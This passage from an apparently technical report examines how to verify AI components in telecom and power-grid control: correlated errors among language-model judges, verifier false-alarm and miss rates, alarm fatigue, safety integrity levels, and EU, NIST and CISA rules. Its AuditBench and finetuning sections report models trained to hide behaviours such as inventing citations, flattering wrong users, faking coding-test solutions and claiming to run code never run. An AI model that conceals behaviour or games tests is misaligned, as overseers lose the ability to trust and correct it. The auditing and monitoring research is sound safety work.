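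Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covers one small application and doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't settle the matter with more tests when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 tests and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion tests. Running that many tests at one per second would take more than 300 years.

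AI programmers share faults too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several vendors, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common fault was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

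Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, so the improvement is less general than it sounds. Voting works well against such an outlier but can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models that graded others tended to overrate those weaker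 than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

Adding more models brings little. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 judges. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence predicted 99.99%. Some of these errors are debatable, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the questions.

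Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The cause is unknown. A similar problem appears with questions about written rules, which are closer to a technical standard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

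### What a second model's approval is worth

The table uses Hossain and colleagues' averages to estimate roughly how this could affect a verifier. It assumes that the component is wrong in 8% of cases and that the verifier answers the same yes-or-no question without seeing the component's answer. It compares a verifier as accurate as the component with a smaller, openly available model, which was right only about 66% of the time but whose errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models.

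| Verifier | Its accuracy | Error correlation | Component's errors it catches | Correct decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally accurate | 92% | 0 | 92% | 8% |
| Leading model from another company | 92% | 0.56 | about 40% | about 4% |
| Smaller model | 66% | 0.07 | about 55% | about 33% |

The second leading model would miss 60% of the component's errors, rather than the 8% expected from its accuracy alone. The smaller model would catch more of them but dispute a third of the correct decisions, which rules it out for gating. A real verifier has a different task from the component, so the correlation between their errors could well be lower, but an operator can't assume this without measuring it.

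A different model may not be a better verifier than the same model in a new session. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weakened by the records of the same-model reviews, which contain no original model output.

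The information available to the verifier seems to matter more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source documents reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, hardly better than guessing, while judges with the documents reached at least 0.775. This fits Xia's result, in which four ordinary meters made more difference than a large safety margin.

Repeating the check also has a limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) considers errors that a verifier never catches, however often it checks. If a component is right 90% of the time and its verifier can never catch 30% of the errors, then even after endless checks, 3% of all the component's decisions are wrong but approved. At most 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.03) = 96.8% of the approved decisions are therefore correct.

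A language model's approval of another language model is thus weak evidence, especially if both read the same text, because a false statement or hidden instruction in that text can mislead both. As with written reasoning, an objection is stronger evidence than an approval.

### Design choices and their costs

The strongest protection against false data is a second source that can overrule the first, but this requires extra hardware and leads to some safe requests being rejected. With one smart meter, Xia's gate approved 19% of the unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11% of the safe ones. With sixteen, the figures were 0.2% and 37%. More accurate meters lower both rates. Reading a meter on request takes minutes, which is acceptable for lifting a solar cap but not for a mobile handover. A mobile operator might compare a phone's report with the neighbouring base station's own measurement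 of that phone's signal, but none of these studies tested this.

Xia proposes to save effort by reading the meters only when the predicted voltage is close to the limit. But that prediction comes from the estimate that an attacker would falsify. Selecting requests by the size of the commanded change would be safer, though it would require more readings. The operator also needs to trace the source of every input to the check, including the verifier's own predictions. This takes engineering time, but Xia's first design failed because one such input still came from the vendors.

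The Claude agents safely released 2 to 5 percentage points less power when the check was enforced outside the component, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For a component that can act on its own, this seems a small loss to accept in exchange for not having to rely on its usual behavior.

If the verifier has to be a language model, the operator should give it the original records and choose a capable model from a different family. The main expense is a set of decisions with known correct answers, which the operator needs to count how often both models fail together. A hundred examples are too few, because a component with an 8% error rate would make only about eight errors. The operator must repeat the count after updates because the dependence between models can change with each version, according to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced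 Bias* (2026).

When the verifier and the component share a specification, a second engineer should write the predicate from the clause without seeing the first version. This roughly doubles the drafting work. A program can then run both versions on values at and around every boundary and list where their results differ. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the two engineers will sometimes make the same mistake, most likely in the hardest clauses, so a third person should work out the correct results for those clauses by hand.

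## How accurate must a verifier be, and how can that be measured?

Even with separate data and a different model from the component's, a verifier makes mistakes, and an operator needs to know how many. Three rates describe them:

- The missed-detection rate is the share of faulty decisions that the verifier doesn't flag.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that it flags.
- Alert precision is the share of flagged decisions that are faulty.

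Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a verifier when faults are rare. If one decision in 10,000 is faulty, a verifier that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

The three rates also depend on what the operator counts as faulty. A verifier that audits reasoning flags shortcuts, but a shortcut can still lead to a correct decision. For example, the component that ignores the neighbouring signal can still make correct handovers at the edge of a cell. Suppose a verifier flags 900 decisions in a day, of which 800 are shortcuts, and 16 of those shortcuts sent a phone to the wrong cell. Its alert precision is 89% if shortcuts count as faults and 1.8% if only wrong decisions do. The other 784 shortcuts are still useful as early warning in monitoring mode, but gating would block all of those correct decisions. The calculations below count only wrong decisions as faults.

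### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

A component that decides once per second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 is faulty, that is about nine faults, and a verifier with a missed-detection rate of 5% finds about eight of them. The number of false alerts depends on the other 86,391 decisions:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,320 | 0.2% |
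| 1% | 864 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

The general formula, with *b* for the share of decisions that are faulty, *d* for the share of faults the verifier catches and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the verifier caught every fault instead of 95%, the precision in the second row would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. People tend to overlook *b* when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

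In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He considered a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) still saw no clear understanding in the field of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

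Most of the monitors in the earlier sections have false-alarm rates far above 0.01%. Even Anthropic's two-stage detector would have refused 0.05% of chatbot queries. Two stages could still greatly help a network verifier. If the first check and a slower second check each have a 1% false-alarm rate and each catch 95% of faults, together they catch 90% and give nine false alerts a day. This holds only if the two checks err independently.

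Monitoring mode avoids individual alerts by watching the share of flagged decisions, but it can't detect rare faults. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier would flag about 872 decisions on an average day, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about 30. For a rise to stand out clearly, say by three times that amount, faults would have to increase from nine a day to about 100. A sliding window can therefore detect a component that has started to go wrong regularly, but not one that makes a few additional serious mistakes.

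### What control rooms already cope with

Grid control rooms already have too many alarms. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) reports that one switching desk at FirstEnergy, a US utility, received an average of 786 alarms a day over six months, and 6,467 on the worst day. Under the industry benchmark used in the paper, 150 a day is acceptable and 300 is the most an operator can manage. A verifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would more than double this desk's load. At a rate of 0.01%, it would add about 17 alerts a day, half of them real.

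The 864 false alerts come to six every ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a British engineering association considers one or two alarms in that time manageable and five probably too many. The article also reports experiments suggesting these limits are cautious. Working refinery operators and pipeline controllers kept up with 25 simulated alarms every ten minutes and fell behind only at 30, when they needed almost 26 seconds for each.

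That seems to leave plenty of room, but the participants had no other tasks, and an alarm about a pipeline is probably quicker to deal with than a claim that a component ignored the A3 condition. At 26 seconds each, 864 alerts a day would take more than six hours to handle. If an engineer had to open the logs and spent five minutes on each alert, one day's alerts would take 72 hours.

People also stop responding to alerts long before they run out of time. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators had routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites an industry survey in which computer security teams received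 an average of 4,484 alerts a day, called 83% of them false and couldn't act on 67%. An operator who has dismissed many false alerts is likely to dismiss a real one too, so the low precision in the table may do more harm than the workload.

Utilities reduce the load by restricting what counts as an alarm. Bhatt and colleagues quote a standard definition that reserves the word for situations where the operator must act promptly. Engineers at OG&E, an Oklahoma utility, sorted the signals from reclosers, which are switches that automatically restore power after a fault. Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023) report in *Keeping Up with the Landscape* that only 9 of 102 signal types required action. Applied to five months of past data, the new sorting would have moved between 60% and 99% of recloser alarms from the operators' main screen to a second screen.

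By that definition, a shortcut that led to a correct decision doesn't count as an alarm. The verifier should record it for the engineers who maintain the component, and interrupt the control room only when a decision is wrong or the share of flagged decisions has clearly risen.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a vendor tests a verifier on *n* faulty decisions and it catches them all. Its true missed-detection rate *p* may still be above zero, because a verifier that misses a share *p* of faults gets through *n* independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

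(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the 95% confidence bound of 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 500 tests with no misses, the vendor can claim only that the missed-detection rate is below about 0.6%. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 790 tests to make the same claim.

Each of these tests must contain a fault, and faults are rare in live traffic. At nine a day, 500 faults would take almost two months to occur, and somebody would have to recognise each one without relying on the verifier. Searching unflagged decisions for missed faults is even less practical. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one in 200,000 unflagged decisions is faulty, so an engineer who reviewed a thousand would almost certainly find none. An operator therefore has to create faults deliberately to measure how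 often the verifier misses them.

False alarms are easier to measure because sound decisions are plentiful. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, the verifier has to pass 30,000 independent sound decisions without a flag. The component makes that many decisions in just over eight hours, but decisions from one shift in a few cells are not independent, so the sample should cover many days and places.

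The bound applies only to faults like those in the test. If all 500 test cases involve coverage holes, and a fifth of real faults involve forged measurements that the verifier never detects, its true missed-detection rate is at least 20%. The 500 results would not reveal this. For example, the simple probe that Kramár and colleagues tested caught most attacks in short prompts but almost none in very long ones. Axelsson raised the same concern about false alarms. An earlier evaluation of intrusion detectors found low false-alarm rates, but it was not a sufficient test because the developers had received training data very similar to the test data.

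An operator should list the kinds of fault it expects, test each kind separately and report the worst result alongside the average. If there are ten kinds and the verifier misses none in 300 tests of each, the results would support a claim that its miss rate is below 1% for each kind. The test team should keep the cases secret from the developers. If the developers correct the verifier after a miss and run the same cases again, a result with no misses shows only that they fixed those cases.

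### A 5% miss rate on the safety scale

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a protective function must work. It limits the average probability of failure when needed for functions needed at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the upper end of each range in the second column.

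| Level | Failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

A verifier that misses 5% of faults falls in the range for SIL 1, the lowest level, if the operator needs it at most once a year. It has only a 21% chance of catching every fault in 30 tests, so a longer test that allows some misses would suit it better. If it missed 10 faults in 200 tests, for example, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 8%, which is still within SIL 1.

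But the verifier in the base-rate example is needed nine times a day, so the column for failures per hour applies. It misses 0.43 faults a day, or 0.018 per hour, which is 1,800 times the upper limit for SIL 1. It could meet that limit only if fewer than one in 1,800 of the missed faults were dangerous. That is conceivable for ordinary handovers, because a bad one usually drops a call or slows the connection, but it isn't a safe assumption for commands to open power lines. Testing the hourly limit directly would also take too long, because a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would require 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure.

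If the verifier only raises alerts, the protective function includes the person who responds. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a post on an engineering forum, gives the usual guidance that anyone who claims an alarm prevents more than nine in ten failures has to treat the alarm system, including the operator, as a safety system with its own integrity level. Suppose the verifier catches 95% of faults and the operator responds correctly to 90% of its alerts. Together they stop 85.5% of faults and miss 14.5%, so they don't reach SIL 1. With an alert precision of 1%, the operator's rate of correct responses would probably be much lower than 90%.

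These comparisons use only the numbers. An integrity level also sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and test the function, and a verifier with a learned part, such as a sparse autoencoder, would have to meet those too.

### Components with known faults

Jiang and colleagues propose measuring a verifier's accuracy on two components, but they haven't carried out the test. The developer trains one component to use a shortcut and builds the other so that its decisions follow the rule. The developer therefore knows the correct verdict for each in advance, which is useful because nobody can work out the correct action for every situation in a live network. If the verifier flags 950 of 1,000 decisions by the first component and 10 of 1,000 by the second, its missed-detection rate is 5% and its false-alarm rate is 1%.

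The second component of the pair has to be a language model rather than a program that applies the A3 inequality, because the internal audit needs to read the model's activations. A model trained on correct examples might learn a shortcut, so the developer has to check its behaviour in situations where the shortcut and the rule lead to different decisions, such as a coverage hole. The first component needs the same check because it might sometimes use the rule, in which case an unflagged decision could be either the verifier's mistake or a correct verdict. A full test would also need a third component that produces routing failures.

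A thousand decisions by one component also test only one shortcut. They support a claim about how reliably the verifier detects that shortcut, but for a claim about shortcuts in general, *n* is closer to the number of different shortcuts tested. A verifier that detected ten out of ten shortcuts could still miss up to 26% of new ones. Jiang and colleagues want shared benchmarks with such components for each protocol procedure, which would at least spread the work of building them.

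### What AuditBench found

The largest published test with planted faults used chatbots. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

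An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | a second model writes many text fragments, which the audited model continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
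| Assisted user sampling | the audited model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | the tool forces the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Ready-made test conversations | the agent reads summaries of 50 conversations that another auditing tool has had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | the tool shifts the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

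The three best tools work without access to activations. Sparse autoencoders, on which Jiang and colleagues' audit depends, gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped in individual cases. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 without them, but in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed directly to the model's faking of solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions and missed the behaviour.

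This is weaker evidence against the network audit than it may seem, because the AuditBench agent had to guess an unknown behaviour from a huge range of possibilities, while a network verifier looks up particular features for a particular rule. But the agent's results also depended strongly on how the fault got into the model, and that does carry over to a network verifier. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. A vendor could therefore report very different detection rates for the same verifier by choosing how to plant the faults.

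AuditBench also reports no false-alarm rate alongside its success rate. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so an operator couldn't calculate alert precision from the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues do mention that models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

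### Do planted faults predict performance on natural ones?

Planted faults may be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports that 15.2% of 18,584 responses from smaller AuditBench models trained on documents mentioned the fictional AI system or company from those documents. In a sample of the responses that did so, 41% were unrelated to the question, and about half of those unrelated responses also described the hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact. A verifier could score well by detecting such leaks, which a component with a natural shortcut wouldn't produce.

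One of AuditBench's developers replied to the note that the benchmark's main results come from the larger Llama models, and that an unusual training format probably explains the broken reasoning Arcadia Alignment also saw in the smaller ones. Another commenter called most of the evidence for damaged models quite weak. A third, whose team had built a tool that searches for leaked training material, reported an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, above every tool in the table. That figure is unpublished. If it holds, the highest score on the benchmark comes from a weakness of the test models, and the team warned that this weakness might lead people to misjudge auditing tools.

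Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. AuditBench's models were trained to conceal their faults, whereas a handover component that ignores its neighbour's signal isn't hiding anything. Tests with planted faults could therefore overstate or understate a verifier's accuracy.

The best way to find out is to try one method on both kinds of fault, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method trains a small, random part of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it with less training than one that doesn't. They first planted five behaviours, including leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, that appeared only when the instructions said nobody would review the answers. The method distinguished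 the altered models from clean ones, which ten standard attacks failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model.

They then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. After training on 5% of the adjustable parameters, it showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. Two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model didn't appear at all. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and the method distinguished it from two models that don't.

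In this case, success on planted faults did carry over to natural ones, but there were only two natural examples, and other researchers had already found both behaviours. Training 3% to 10% of the parameters separated the models best for most of the five planted behaviours, but separating Gemma from the other two models required training 15% to 25%. An auditor who had chosen the setting using the planted faults might therefore have missed Gemma's fault. A network verifier also has thresholds, such as the number of handover features that must be active, and values chosen using planted shortcuts could similarly be wrong for natural ones.

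Operators could make their test faults more natural by letting them arise during training, as real ones do, rather than teaching them deliberately. A developer could train twenty components on recorded data without any coverage holes, test them in simulated coverage holes and keep those that fail, each of which would have found its own shortcut. This takes more work than teaching a shortcut, and the developer wouldn't know exactly what each component had learned.

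### What nobody has measured on real traffic

Test components can provide a verifier's missed-detection and false-alarm rates, but alert precision also depends on how common faults are. Jiang and colleagues identify two missing quantities: how often decisions on real traffic are shortcuts or routing failures, and how often those decisions are also incorrect.

How often shortcuts lead to wrong decisions may matter more than the verifier's own accuracy. If 1% of 86,400 daily decisions are shortcuts and one shortcut in 100 is wrong, a perfect verifier would still flag 864 decisions a day, of which about nine would be wrong. Its precision, about 1%, would be roughly that of the verifier with a 1% false-alarm rate. If only one decision in 10,000 is a shortcut and half of those are wrong, half of the perfect verifier's alerts would point to wrong decisions. The published evidence doesn't rule out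 either case.

An operator could start measuring both with a component in shadow mode. Engineers would draw a random sample of decisions, rerun each with one signal value changed, and work out the correct action from the rule and the state of the network. If they confirmed 300 shortcuts and none had led to a wrong decision, that would show that fewer than about 1% of shortcuts do. The sample would have to include nights, crowded events and newly installed cells, because a shortcut that is harmless on an ordinary weekday may fail in those conditions.

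## Could regulators accept a verifier's findings as evidence?

An operator that has measured its verifier's error rates still needs a regulator or a court to accept the results. No telecom, grid or nuclear regulator is known to have accepted findings from inside a model as proof that the model is safe. Most of what public bodies have published on AI in infrastructure is voluntary guidance. The main binding text is the EU AI Act, and its relevant duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that few guardrails have emerged for the most acute risks of AI. A verifier could still supply some of the records that the guidance and the Act call for.

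### What CISA and its partners advise

The most detailed guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries jointly published on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as generators and water pumps.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may not be reliable enough and language models can produce plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety, so the warning covers a command that could cut off a hospital, but probably not an ordinary handover.

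The agencies would keep language models away from safety decisions, which leaves little room for the internal audit that Jiang and colleagues propose, because it works only on language models. CISA also observes that the AI close to the equipment is typically a predictive model, while language models typically work in business systems. In a plant that follows the guidance, the internal audit therefore wouldn't work on the components that can do the most physical harm. The advice also affects the verifier, because a language-model judge that decides whether to release a dangerous command is itself making a safety decision. A fixed program that compares predicted power flows with limits avoids this problem.

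The agencies encourage operators to explore tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but they call it "an open question" whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology. They also warn that AI decisions can be hard to trace, which complicates regulatory audits. An internal audit is meant to solve this problem, but the agencies don't endorse any method of solving it.

The agencies advise operators to log each AI component's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the component its own identity in the log so that its actions aren't mistaken for those of a person or another program. Operators should also know how often the system raises false alarms compared with the base rate of real problems. They need the same figure for the verifier's own alerts. In the agencies' fictional example of a generator, false alarms have to be rare, and each alarm has to come with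 enough context for someone to act on it, which an alert reading "A3 features inactive" would not give control room staff.

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The LTE study and Rafy's grid simulation belong to the first stage.

The agencies also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and add each new way the system can fail to their safety procedures. An alert in monitoring mode could be one of those thresholds, and the safety procedures should also cover the verifier's own failures.

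In one recommendation, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to the network. This suits monitoring mode better than gating mode. A verifier that only raises alerts can work from a copy of the data, but one that blocks decisions has to send every verdict back, so it would probably have to run inside the control network, where it would be harder for an outside auditor to operate.

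### NIST's planned profile

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April 2026 that the US standards agency NIST would write a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general framework for AI risks to a particular field. The note lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for their recommendations, and plant monitors that detect when conditions move outside the range they were verified for. A verifier could contribute to both, but the note doesn't specify any tests or pass marks.

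Deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, would help an auditor reproduce a decision, but it wouldn't ensure that the decision was sound. The hypothetical component that ignores the neighbouring cell is deterministic, and it still fails in a coverage hole.

NIST does not appear to have released a public draft of the profile since the concept note. Its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the note after an update on 30 September 2026. The general framework is voluntary, and according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency is revising that as well. NIST did publish a preliminary draft of a separate profile in December 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), but it concerns cybersecurity in general rather than infrastructure.

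NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency, advises organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents to validate and secure their monitors and to retain evidence after an incident. These practices are voluntary and may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. An operator that followed them would have to test its verifier as well as the AI component it checks.

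Voluntary documents can later become requirements or benchmarks. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US government contractors must now implement an earlier NIST catalogue of security controls. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use the cybersecurity profile as a de facto benchmark. The same might happen to the infrastructure profile, though it does not yet contain anything a court could apply.

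### What the EU AI Act will require

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's recitals, such a component directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without it. Also according to the recitals, components that serve only cybersecurity do not qualify.

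Under this definition, a verifier that includes a learned part, such as a sparse autoencoder, might count as a high-risk AI system even when the component it audits does not. A component that orders handovers is probably not a safety component, because it runs the network rather than protecting it. A verifier that blocks dangerous switching commands may be one, because it protects the grid and the grid could run without it. A power-flow program with limits that engineers wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI. These are inferences from the text, and an authority could read it differently.

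Four of the duties for high-risk systems bear on a verifier's records:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a verifier could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | the system logs events automatically, and the provider and the operator keep the logs they control for at least six months | the verdict on each decision and the reason for it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | people can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | alerts, provided that few of them are false |
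| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | the provider achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, states it in the instructions, and protects the system against errors and manipulation | test results on known faults, and a fallback |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | the provider reports a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it | a record from which to reconstruct what happened |

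The Act doesn't require an independent verifier for any of this. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance and don't have to involve an outside body. The provider could add a verifier's findings to its technical documentation, where they would support a claim about accuracy but wouldn't replace the other evidence.

An amending law postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Components already on the market by the new date fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that updates a language model every few months may well make such a change, depending on which updates the authorities consider significant.

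### Safety standards and sector regulators

Engineers usually show that a protective function is reliable by following a functional-safety standard, but the existing standards don't fit learned models well. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines the integrity levels in the previous section, advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at every level except the lowest.

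ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, addresses AI directly but only describes approaches and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, can fill gaps in those standards with other known methods, or have no adequate method. An internal audit might one day become one of the methods that fill the gaps, but its developers would first have to show how many faults it misses. ISO and IEC intend a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements, but vendors can't claim to conform to its parts while they are still drafts. CISA noted in December 2025 that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and instead recommended standards from ETSI, the European telecom standards body, that concern cybersecurity.

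For now, the most practical route is probably to keep the AI out of the safety function. In Rafy's design, the agent can reach the equipment only through a fixed check of power flows and limits. Engineers could assess that check as conventional software, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the language model is trustworthy. An internal audit would then be additional evidence about the quality of the decisions.

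Sector regulators have said less about verifiers than about AI in general. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers developers principles rather than licensing rules. In North America, grid operators must meet NERC's mandatory reliability standards whatever software they use, so a verifier's finding of no errors would not excuse a violation.

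The OCC (2026), which regulates US banks, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with separate components for testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and independent challenge. A telecom or grid regulator could ask for the same separation between the people who build an AI component and the people who challenge it.

### What an audit report would have to contain

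None of these texts sets a format for a verifier's reports. The example below shows the minimum an outsider would need for the design by Jiang and colleagues. Its version numbers are invented, and its other figures come from the LTE study and the earlier examples.

| Item | Example entry | What the reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | model version 4.1, fingerprint of its weights | whether the audited version is the one in service |
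| Predicate library | version 2.3, 15 concepts, edition of TS 36.331, names of the approvers | whether the rules match the standard |
| Baseline | 58 handover features, with the autoencoder that defines them | whether a second audit reaches the same verdicts |
| Control results | handover accuracy falls from 96% to 0% without these features, and changes by less than 2 points without random ones | whether the decisions depend on the features |
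| Alert tolerance | 4% of the last 1,000 decisions, set before deployment | whether someone raised the limit after an alert |
| Error rates | missed faults and false alarms for each kind of planted fault | how much a clean verdict is worth |
| Coverage | share of decisions marked "not audited" | how much the verifier never looked at |
| Decision log | one entry per decision | whether the summary figures are correct |

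An entry in the decision log might record a serving cell at −98 dBm, a neighbour at −93 dBm, an event offset of 3 dB, a hysteresis of 1 dB, and that the condition had held for 320 ms. It would also show that four of the 58 handover features were active, against a threshold of ten, that the component ordered a handover, and that the verifier returned "shortcut" in monitoring mode.

A regulator can check half of that entry by putting the recorded values into the A3 inequality. To check the number of active features, the regulator needs the model, the autoencoder and the exact input. Saving the activations instead would take about 8 MB per decision for a model the size of the one in the LTE study, given an input of 500 word fragments, eight layers, and 1,024 two-byte numbers per fragment in each layer. At one decision per second, that is roughly 700 GB a day. Saving the inputs and software versions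 and rerunning disputed decisions would take less space, but it works only if a rerun gives the same result, so the operator would also have to record any random seeds.

A complete report also shouldn't be public, because an attacker would learn from it which features to keep active. The operator could give the regulator the complete report and publish only the error rates, the coverage and the number of alerts.

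### A record that nobody can quietly alter

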